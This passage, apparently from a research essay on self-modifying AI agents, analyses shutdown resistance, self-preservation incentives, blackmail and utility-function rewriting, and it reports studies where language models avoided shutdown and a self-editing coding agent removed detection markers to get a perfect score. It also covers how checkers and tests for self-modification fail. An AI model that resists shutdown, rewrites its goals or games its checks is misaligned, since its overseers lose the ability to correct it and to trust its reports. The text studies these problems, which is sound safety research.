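McFadzean's two-regime rule, which minimises risk whenever an option exceeds the tolerance ε, doesn't settle the case either. Both options have a risk of 1, so they tie, and the rule ignores units when risk exceeds ε.

Now suppose that keeping the doors shut gives the sprinklers a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving the computer, though not the units. If the computer survives, the agent will make 10 more units. The two-regime agent keeps the doors shut, and it would do the same if the warehouse held 100 million units. A penalty agent keeps them shut only if

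0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × D > 100 − D,

which means that D must be above 99,990.

Whether the two-regime agent has a preference for survival depends partly on how we define a preference. Economists often define preferences by choices, and by that standard an agent that gives up any number of units for any reduction in its risk prefers survival to everything else. The agent ignores its own survival when the risk is below ε, but that makes no difference to the people who wanted the units it gave up.

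With a tolerance of 0.001, an agent facing a risk of 0.002 would let the warehouse burn to reduce the risk to 0.0019. But a designer would most want the agent to weigh other things against its own survival during an emergency, because people and property are likely to be in danger too.

### Threats

Someone can threaten to attack the agent unless it gives something up, rather than offer it a bribe in return for its destruction. Suppose an intruder who can corrupt the agent's code beyond repair demands 6 of the 10 units that Keep yields. The agent expects no attack if it complies and a 1 percent chance of one if it refuses. It would also lose all 10 units in an attack.

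| Treatment of destruction | Pay 6 units | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 9.9 | Refuse |
| Penalty of 5,000 | 4 | −40.1 | Pay |
| Exclude every option with a risk | 4 | no value | Pay |
| Two-regime rule with ε = 0.001 | risk of 0 | risk of 0.01 | Pay |
| Leave destroyed futures out of the average | 4 | 10 | Refuse |

An agent that assigns probability p to the attack will give up at most p × (10 + D) units to avoid it. With a penalty D of 5,000, it hands over 6 units whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 0.12 percent. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, so the agent gives in to less believable threats.

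Exclusion removes the blackmailer's leverage only in the last row, where the agent ignores futures in which it has been destroyed. An agent that excludes every risky option is worse off than the penalty agent, because it cannot refuse if there is any chance of an attack. The two-regime agent ignores threats below its tolerance but will give up anything to avoid one above it.

One drawback of ignoring destruction is that the agent won't pay for protection against it, such as a smoke alarm. Suppose the agent can buy a lock for 1 unit that makes the attack impossible. The penalty agent buys it, since 9 units and no attack is better than either paying or refusing. The agent in the last row compares 9 with 10 and doesn't buy the lock.

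A designer might want an agent that buys locks and alarms but never pays a blackmailer. This makes sense because a blackmailer has less reason to make a threat if he knows the agent won't pay, whereas a fire starts regardless of the agent's policy. But the penalty agent can't deter a blackmailer just by announcing that it will refuse, because he can work out that once the threat arrives, paying is worth 4 to the agent and refusing is worth −40.1.

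### Changing goals to deter blackmail

The agent could make its refusal to give in to blackmail believable by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial agent might publicly rewrite its utility function so that giving in carries a large negative utility. Potential blackmailers who believed it had done this would probably leave it alone.

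Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to help it do better by its old function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. The first condition can hold when others respond to the function itself, because changing behaviour alone is then not enough. They give the example of a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. This example is their answer to the objection that the condition looks contradictory, since an agent could apparently adopt any behaviour that scores better by its old function and keep the function.

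The penalty agent can use its present function to decide whether to rewrite itself so that it never pays a blackmailer. Suppose that a blackmailer attacks anyway with probability q. By the present function, the rewrite is worth 10 − 5,010 × q, while staying open to blackmail and paying 6 units is worth 4. The rewrite is therefore better if q is below about 0.0012, or 1 in 835. Because of the penalty, the agent is easy to blackmail but also cautious about relying on deterrence.

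This change looks like self-destruction in the sense of a change of goals, because the new agent would accept its own ruin rather than pay. But the old agent endorses the change because it expects the new goals to lead to better results, judged by its old goals. Gandhi refuses his pill because he expects it to lead to worse results, judged by his current goals. A rule against every change of goals would forbid both this change and Gandhi's pill.

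The rewrite is also hard to specify. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand, and that an agent may still want to pay some of its enemies to become allies. Commitments can also conflict. If two agents must split $100 and each has rewritten itself to insist on at least $80, both get nothing.

One suggestion for handling threats in the style of Pascal's mugging is that the agent stop caring about the very unlikely disasters those threats rely on. This works like a tolerance, and it could also lead the agent to neglect unlikely disasters that nobody is threatening.

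An agent can approve each change in a series and still end up working against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips.

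To prevent this, the agent could have used the first rewrite to add a large penalty for any later change that its original function would count as a loss. But its allies would then have less reason to trust its new goals, because those goals would still be subject to the old ones.

Miller and colleagues also tell a story about an agent that has come to care about people and fears that its earlier self planted code to turn it back into a paperclip maximiser. The agent considers destroying itself to prevent this but decides that the danger is too unlikely. If the danger had been more likely, destroying itself could have been the right choice by its own goals, but an exclusion agent could never make that choice.

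### The value of being switched off

An operator who switches an agent off also ends its activity, at least for a while. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator will do this at noon, when the agent will have made 10 units. Otherwise the agent will run until evening and make 20 in all. The agent can give up 1 unit to disable the switch, which cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 1 percent, or to trip the switch, which raises it to 99 percent.

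If the agent counts only units, leaving the switch alone is worth 15 and disabling it is worth 18.9, so it disables the switch. A penalty for being switched off makes this worse. With a penalty of 5,000, the agent would give up every unit it could make to avoid being switched off.

The designer could instead reward shutdown. Let s be the total value of stopping at noon, including the 10 units. The agent disables the switch if s is below about 18, trips it if s is above about 22, and leaves it alone in between. This middle range exists only because tampering loses the agent a unit, and it shifts with how much the agent expects to make by evening. If the agent discovers how to make 40 units by then, the range becomes about 38 to 42, and an agent whose s is still 20 disables the switch.

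Martin and colleagues' death-seeking agent is an example of setting the value of death too high, though *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that it at least doesn't resist shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists other proposals, including one to make the agent do useful work to earn its shutdown and one to keep adjusting its utility so that stopping and continuing are always worth the same.

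Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the dilemma general. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that:

- the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on the menu
- it prefers a higher chance of a better gamble
- it doesn't care about moving probability between equally good gambles
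- it plans by predicting its later choices
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent reliably causes or prevents the button press, depending on whether it prefers what it expects with the button pressed or unpressed.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which can change what an agent prefers to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. A request from a worried operator is also evidence that continuing will go badly. If the request leads the agent to expect a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −500, continuing until evening is worth 0.9 × 20 − 50 = −32, and the agent would rather stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a direct reason not to tamper with the button. Both replies depend on the agent sharing the operator's concerns to some degree. Thorstad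 thinks that those who expect a catastrophe have to show why an agent wouldn't share them, while Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if the agent doesn't.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle this. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, that shutdown took priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

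These models seem to have resisted mainly because they had a task to finish and their instructions were unclear. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), a more recent set of tests, agents that did not comply gave reasons that included the priority of their task and doubts about whether the request was authorised. These reasons may not be what caused the behaviour, but they are consistent with an agent that values its task and places no separate value on stopping. Such an agent can resist shutdown even if it assigns no penalty to self-destruction.

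### Succession, surrender and destruction

McFadzean tries to avoid the dilemma by distinguishing three ways an agent can end. In authorised succession, the agent hands over to a successor that has an intact kernel and keeps the agent's identity, authority and constraints. In authorised surrender, the agent halts without resisting and without evaluating its own end as an outcome. This is meant to make shutdown possible without giving the agent a reason to seek or avoid it. Destruction is physical annihilation that the agent doesn't bring about and that involves neither succession nor surrender.

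Once the shutdown signal arrives, a halting routine could stop the agent without the agent comparing possible futures, much as an emergency stop cuts the power to a factory machine. But the agent also makes choices before the signal arrives, and some of them affect whether it arrives.

In the noon example, surrender leaves the kernel intact, so it adds nothing to the agent's kernel-risk. If the risks are within the tolerance, the agent compares its options by U. If U counts units, disabling the switch is worth 18.9 and leaving it alone 15, so the agent disables the switch in the morning, even though it would have surrendered at noon if the signal had come.

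U could instead leave out every future that ends in surrender. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 20 and disabling it 19, so the agent wouldn't interfere. But the agent would also ignore anything that happened if it did surrender, such as a machine left running unattended.

McFadzean answers that surrender is permitted but not mandatory, and that rules built on top of the framework determine whether the agent resists. So he stipulates that the agent halts in certain cases but doesn't explain why the agent would let those cases arise. A stipulation can still be useful, and an emergency stop is an example. But the designer has to supply the rules against tampering and decide who may order a surrender, which is one of the things agents in *ShutdownMod* say they doubt.

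### Futures of different lengths

Thornley proposes to remove the comparison that creates the dilemma by training agents to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later. His theorem doesn't apply to such agents. An agent with an ordinary utility function would lack this preference only if the two were exactly tied, and any small change in its prospects would break the tie. He would therefore train agents so that their lack of preference survives such changes.

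Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

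Suppose the agent prefers stopping at noon with 11 units to stopping at noon with 10, but has no preference between either of these and stopping in the evening with 20. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give both noon futures the same value as the evening one, and therefore the same value as each other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, and they call the noon and evening futures incomparable.

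An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use to its operator. Thornley argues that capable agents won't face a simple choice between the two, because they can never be certain when they will be switched off. If an agent gave some shutdown time a probability of zero and updated in the usual way, the probability would stay at zero whatever the agent learned. So every option is a gamble that gives each possible shutdown time some chance. The argument then continues in four steps.

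1. With some further conditions on how the agent ranks gambles, POST implies that it also has no preference between gambles with different sets of possible lengths.
2. An agent that has no preference between some outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who doesn't mind which of five flavours of ice cream they get won't bribe the seller to favour one.
3. It follows that the agent won't pay to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. More exactly, if two options have the same possible shutdown times, and one is at least as good given each time and better given some time, the agent chooses that one.
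4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or other resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. The agent therefore doesn't resist, provided that it never picks an option when it prefers another one that is available.

In the noon example, leaving the switch alone yields 10 units if the agent stops at noon and 20 if it stops in the evening. Disabling the switch yields 9 or 19. An expected utility maximiser disables it because doing so makes stopping in the evening more likely. A neutral agent leaves the switch alone because that is better by 1 unit whichever time it stops.

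Neutrality doesn't determine a choice when one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Suppose maintaining a machine lowers output by noon from 10 units to 8 but raises output by evening from 20 to 23. Thornley extends Neutrality to a rule that adds up the utilities for each possible shutdown time without weighting them by how probable that time is. If units count equally at both times, maintenance scores 31 and neglect scores 30, so the agent maintains the machine. A designer can also make some shutdown times count for more than others. Either way, the agent acts as though nothing it does could change when it will be switched off.

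### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train this condition into simple agents. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and a button on the grid delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. On run i, a coin worth c earns a reward of

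λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the greatest coin value the agent can collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent has chosen the long run four times in a row, its reward is multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.23 if it switches. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

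The researchers proved that every policy that is optimal under this reward over more than one run is as neutral and useful as possible. They measured neutrality by how random the choice of length is, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. They measured usefulness by the expected fraction of available coins that the agent collects at the chosen length. Thornley and colleagues' agents learned to be both neutral and useful, but Cullen and colleagues note that the experiments used only a simple learning method on a single grid.

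Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. The default reward in the table is the value of each coin.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

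The neutral agents were also more useful on the new grids, though less so on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task, one with the default reward and one to be neutral. In a separate test of 100 prompts, each model could influence a human overseer to gain a higher expected reward. The model trained with the default reward did so 91 percent of the time, and the one trained to be neutral did so 47 percent. This is weak evidence for neutrality, because a model that had only learned to choose at random would score about the same.

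A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, run on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one prompt, the model has to write a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 percent chance of being stopped early, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40 percent chance of being stopped late, with one that scores 9. It can change the chances to 30 and 70 percent, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Changing the chances raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each stopping time, so a neutral model shouldn't do it.

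| Model | Average probability of intervening, before and after training | Share of prompts where intervening was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.594, 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.530, 0 |

Random choice would have moved the averages towards 0.5, so these results are much better evidence. The models also applied their training to a new kind of choice, since the training questions contained no probabilities. But a 0.30 probability of intervening is far from the reliable refusal that the theory predicts. If a model chose its answers with this probability, it would have about a 97 percent chance of intervening at least once in ten independent opportunities.

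Control questions also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured intervening when this raised the score for each stopping time, and was close to indifferent when intervening carried no penalty, as a neutral agent should be. Llama was reluctant to intervene even when doing so was better for each stopping time. It may have learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown timing, which could be safe but isn't neutrality. Both models are small and were answering multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave over a long task.

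### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform badly when more time would be valuable. He compares them to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether they go to jail. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a neutral one chooses each run half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

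Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss is real, but it comes from the same feature that prevents resistance, since an agent that will make sacrifices for more time whenever time is valuable will also make them to disable an off switch. Operators can reduce the loss by deciding themselves how long the agent runs. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weak.

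Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In an example of Thornley's, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent, which reduces the user's expected gain from $100 to $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can switch such an agent off and retrain it. This is a good reply if the damage is small and people notice it in time.

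Another problem arises when an agent can arrange in advance to be switched off only if it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent will have 20 or 40 units by evening, while a shutdown at noon leaves 10 either way. If the agent doesn't interfere, an evening shutdown leaves 30 units on average. Now suppose it can build a device that makes a noon shutdown 99 percent likely after bad news but resists shutdown after good news, making it only 1 percent likely. Evening shutdowns then mostly follow good news, so their average rises to 39.8 units. Under the rule that adds up utilities without weighting them by probability, the agent builds the device if doing so uses less than 4.9 units.

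Thornley accepts that neutral agents have this incentive but expects it to matter little, because such arrangements use resources and the ones that use the least will usually be easy for people to see. The example shows that a small loss of resources doesn't always deter an agent, so the incentive seems to be a serious weakness for agents that can write code or build other agents.

Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent into bad trades. It might swap 11 units at noon for 20 in the evening, then swap that for 10 at noon, because it has no preference between the options at each step. It ends up with a future it likes less than the one it started with. To avoid such losses, an agent might rewrite itself to complete its preferences, which would remove the safeguard. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any trade that would leave it worse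 off than an option it has already given up. This works if training produces agents that keep to their plans, which the experiments didn't test.

### Incomparable, excluded or penalised

Incomparability differs from a penalty because no number of units makes a neutral agent prefer one shutdown time to another. It differs from exclusion because early shutdown remains an option, which the agent can rank against other shutdowns at the same time. In the fire, a neutral agent that would stop at the same moment either way opens the doors because 100 units are better than none, while strict exclusion gives an agent no basis for doing so.

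But incomparability doesn't protect the agent from destroying itself. Suppose Wipe counted as a shutdown, and each option had a small chance of resulting in the other's shutdown time. Keep yields 0 units if the agent stops at once and 10 if it survives until evening. If the other party provides B units in every case, Wipe yields B if the deletion works and 10 + B if it fails. Wipe is better by B units at either shutdown time, so a neutral agent would delete itself for a single unit.

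Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A crash or deletion without that signal is then an ordinary event within a trajectory, which the agent weighs as an expected utility maximiser would. A robot that is neutral about its off switch can still wait for traffic to pass before it crosses a road. Upgrade is again worth 19.98, and the agent accepts Wipe only if B is higher. A designer can add a finite penalty for crashes and deletions while keeping the agent neutral about the signal. A blackmailer could still threaten to corrupt the agent's code, but the agent wouldn't give anything up to stop someone from sending the shutdown signal.

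## How an agent could tell which changes are destructive

A penalty for crashes and deletions and a rule that excludes changes leading to them both work only if the agent can tell which changes those are. The running example gives the crash risk of Upgrade as one in a thousand. An agent looking at new code has to estimate that risk itself, and a wrong estimate undermines both treatments.

### Why no checker is right about every change

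Suppose the agent has a checker that reads proposed code and reports whether an agent running it would go on making units. For any program P, we can propose a change that makes the agent run P to the end and then carry on exactly as before. If P finishes, the change only delays the agent. If P never finishes, the agent hangs and makes no more units. We could therefore use a checker that got every such case right to determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

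Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general procedure can decide whether a program would refuse Gandhi's pill or whether it would ever delete itself.

A designer can still build a checker that never passes a bad change, but it must reject infinitely many good ones. If it rejected only finitely many good changes, someone could add them to a list of exceptions, and the checker and list together would decide every case, which Rice's theorem rules out. There is also no best checker of this kind, because anyone who establishes that a rejected change is good can improve the checker by adding that change to the list. The simplest such checker rejects every change, so an agent that uses it can never modify itself.

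The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because an agent doesn't have to consider every possible program. It can limit itself to programs that are easy to check, such as those that always finish because every loop repeats a fixed number of times. An operator can also set a timer that restores the old code if the new code stops responding.

Rice's theorem also covers only a program's behaviour. A checker can confirm that a new version still contains the old evaluator's code by comparing the two files character for character. But whether the new version ever runs that code, or acts on the result, is a question about behaviour, and so is whether it meets McFadzean's requirement that every irreversible change pass through the evaluator.

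### What a fallible verdict is worth

If the checker can be wrong, the agent needs the probability that a change is fatal as well as the checker's verdict. In a made-up example, 1 in 100 proposed changes is fatal, and the checker passes 90 percent of the harmless changes and 5 percent of the fatal ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it passes 8,910 harmless changes and 5 fatal ones, so a change that passes has about a 0.056 percent chance of being fatal. It also rejects 1,085 changes, of which 990, or 91 percent, are harmless.

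An agent with a tolerance of 0.001 can install a change that passes the checker. An agent with a penalty of 5,000 values an upgrade to 20 units at about 17.2, so it prefers the upgrade to Keep. But if the checker actually passes 20 percent of fatal changes, the risk is about 0.0022. This exceeds the tolerance and lowers the upgrade's value to about 8.8, so neither agent should install it. Both decisions depend on how often the checker misses a fatal change. The designer can estimate that rate only by testing the checker on changes already known to be fatal, and new kinds of fatal change may not resemble those.

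### Rewriting only after a proof

An agent could avoid this uncertainty by requiring proof before it changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that solves problems by any method its designer chooses while running a separate proof search. It searches for new code and a proof that switching to that code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its utility function, and whatever the designer knows about its environment. When the machine finds such a proof, it installs the new code, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof search.

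A rewrite has to be better than continuing to search, taking into account everything the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

This checker is conservative. If the axioms are true and the proof rules are sound, the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. But it ignores every good change whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this as a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent system of this strength can't prove some truths.

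But the proofs are only as reliable as their axioms. To prove that Upgrade is worth 19.98 units, the machine needs an axiom that the crash risk is 0.001. If the real risk is 0.6, Upgrade is worth only 8 units, less than Keep. The proof is still valid, so the machine installs the code anyway.

The machine also tests for gains in utility, not for destruction. If it can prove that Wipe is its best option, it will delete itself unless the designer has penalized or excluded that option.

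### Successors that reason in the same way

Demanding proof causes another difficulty when the new code also acts on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only if its theory T proves that the act will achieve its goal. It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and theory.

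1. The agent can prove that the successor will take an act only if T proves that the act achieves the goal.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude that any such act really will achieve the goal.
3. This requires T to prove statements of the form "if T proves S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove such a statement only if it already proves S.

The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each act the successor might take is good. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can handle situations the agent hasn't thought through.

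The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T is strong enough to prove that theory sound. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker theory. If the agent starts with a sequence of 100 theories, each able to prove the next one sound, it runs out of theories after about 100 rewrites.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe partial ways around this, but trusting successors too much is also dangerous. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", a series of agents want a button to be pressed eventually. If each can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, each can leave the job to the next, and nobody ever presses the button.

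The obstacle doesn't arise for a successor that does no reasoning, so an agent that acts only on proof might be able to prove that Wipe yields B units but not that a cleverer version of itself would do any good. The difficulty of finding a proof is therefore a poor guide to danger, though this is no reason to think that proof-based agents would usually delete themselves.

### Small errors that grow

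Every real agent reasons imperfectly, and the worst-case collapse that Tětek and colleagues describe depends on the kind of imperfection. The table applies their formulas with an error of 0.01 in each case and a discount factor of 0.9, which limits the value of the agent's whole future to 10.

| The agent's imperfection | Largest loss at step 1 | At step 50 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 short of the best | 0.01 | 1.75 | 10 |
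| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Utilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An error of 0.01 means something different in each row, so the useful comparison is how each loss changes over time. Only the loss from imperfect choice gets worse, because an agent that chooses imperfectly can install a successor that chooses much worse. An agent with false beliefs makes the rewrites that look best by those beliefs, and its successors keep optimising by the same beliefs.

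Tětek and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a chain of programs, each of which always installs the next. With the figures above, the first 66 programs take the best action, and every program from the 67th onward takes the worst. By step 67 the agent has lost everything it could still gain, but discounted to step 1, that loss is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096. This is within the margin of 0.01, so the first program counts as nearly optimal, though there is no guarantee that later programs are.

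A penalty delays this collapse but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agent loses an extra 5,000 units when it starts to act badly, which is 500 times the value of its whole future. The discounted loss is still below 0.01 if the collapse is at least 125 steps away, so the penalty moves the collapse from step 67 to step 126. Making a large penalty ten times larger delays the collapse by only about 22 more steps.

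Exclusion doesn't have this problem if the checker can follow the chain to its end, because an excluded option has no value for discounting to shrink. A checker that looks less far ahead could also catch the 67th program just before the agent installs it, because that program acts badly at once. But by then the agent has rewritten itself 65 times, and the check helps only if all those rewrites left it in place.

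Another example from Tětek and colleagues, which doesn't need a long delay, has a successor that behaves well after a common observation, but a rare one makes it behave badly forever. (Their text has the two observations the wrong way round.) With the figures above, the rare observation can have a probability of 0.001 and lead to a loss of 9 units. The expected loss is then 0.009, again within the margin, so the agent may accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of complete failure for no gain.

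Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its own imprecision would help an agent in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They suggest studying agents that can reason about their own limits more precisely than they can predict the world.

### Edits that raise utility and destroy learning

An agent can also lose the ability to learn even if it chooses each edit correctly by its own utility function. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a program that learns to predict labels from examples. The program modifies itself whenever it can prove that doing so immediately raises its utility, whereas a Gödel machine would also consider what it might gain by waiting.

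Suppose the program sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on 10 different numbers, even random ones. If the program has only 10 examples, a perfect fit at that degree is therefore no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly.

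The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 9 on a line, it is 10. If the VC dimension is finite, then for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever their source, but if it is infinite, no number is enough for every source.

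Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by its own edits has finite VC dimension. Checking each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains only one rule has no capacity, but a learner that can use its data to choose among infinitely many such versions may be able to fit anything.

They then give two conditions under which the learner destroys the guarantee. An edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit must always be available, and the utility function must reward extra capacity. The learner then accepts such edits without end. The second condition largely explains the result, since an agent rewarded for capacity will unsurprisingly acquire too much of it. Wang and colleagues answer that an agent without this reward can also cross the boundary if nothing limits its capacity. Edits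 that reduce capacity can also cause harm, since a learner that moves to a machine with a small fixed memory may no longer be able to learn things it could learn before.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often predict new cases well, even though they have far more capacity than the classical theory would justify for the data they get. The theorem shows that a designer can no longer rely on a guarantee that covers every source of data. How much this matters depends on the data the agent encounters.

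This kind of damage would be hard to detect under either treatment. The agent keeps running and its utility rises with each edit, so a test for crashes or falling utility would miss it. Wang and colleagues propose two tests for each edit. The error on separate test data must fall by a set margin beyond what chance could explain, and the new version must belong to a family of limited capacity that was fixed in advance. The capacity limit is an exclusion rule, because no improvement in the test score can compensate for breaking it.

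With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, and the margin is 0.01, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. The guarantee depends on the tests staying in place, and an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying a similar test to any change in them, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to check the final checker.

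### How self-rewriting programs handle broken versions

Programs that rewrite their own code now exist, and they rely on testing. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, drops Schmidhuber's requirement for a proof that each change helps, because such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same language model. It repeatedly picks one of these agents to edit its own code, then tests the new version on programming problems. The best score on one set of problems, SWE-bench, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

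A new version enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. The system therefore excludes versions that have lost the ability to continue, and it uses scores to rank the rest. Versions that work but score badly can stay in the archive, with a lower chance of becoming parents.

Agents could manipulate the tests themselves. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run a tool. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims. Wang and colleagues warn about this sort of weakness.

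Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, report how often such checks fail. Their system, ELITE, creates seven new versions of an agent in each round, combines useful parts of them into one, and keeps the old agent if the combined version fails its checks. The checks are ordinary scripts that test whether the code compiles, has the required interfaces and changes only permitted files. The combined version must also pass a brief trial run. The system doesn't use scores on programming problems to decide what to keep. The table covers one run of ten rounds.

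| Check | Versions checked | Rejected | Reasons for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual versions | 48 | 7 | 6 false alarms, 1 change to a forbidden file |
| Combined versions | 7 | 2 | 1 use of tools in the wrong order, 1 excess of tool calls |

Six of the seven individual versions that the checks rejected were therefore acceptable, as one would expect from a conservative checker. These false alarms did little harm, because each round produced several other versions to draw on. Without the checks, self-modification made the agent worse than it was at the start. The initial agent solved an average of 62.7 percent of problems across three sets, while the final agents, over three runs, averaged 76.1 percent with the checks and 52.0 percent without them.

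A change could pass the checks and still make the agent worse. In the run shown in the table, two of the five accepted updates lowered the agent's score. In one round, six individual versions solved between 76.7 and 83.3 percent of problems, and the seventh solved 3.3 percent. That version had lost nearly all its ability without deleting anything, and a test of whether code compiles isn't designed to detect such a loss.

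### A separate value for failure

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models changes to an agent's harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around a language model. Each attempt to modify the harness returns either a valid modification or, if it fails to produce one, the symbol ⊥. When an attempt returns ⊥, the system keeps the current agent and counts the attempt, but never evaluates ⊥ as an agent.

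The value ⊥ looks like McFadzean's undefined value, but failed attempts still count in the probabilities. If 20 of 100 attempts return ⊥ and 8 of the other 80 give good modifications, the chance of a good modification is 8 percent. Leaving out the failures would give 10 percent. Martin and colleagues' death percept works similarly, since it also assigns the otherwise missing probability to a named outcome.

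Cai and colleagues also assign ⊥ an improvement of zero and a change of zero, which makes sense because a failed attempt leaves the old agent running. If a crash in Upgrade returned the agent to its old code, Upgrade would be worth 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 10 = 19.99, and neither a penalty nor an exclusion would be needed. Testing a change on a copy makes a fatal outcome recoverable. According to Cai and colleagues, a system called MOSS also restores the old version if an installed update fails its health checks.

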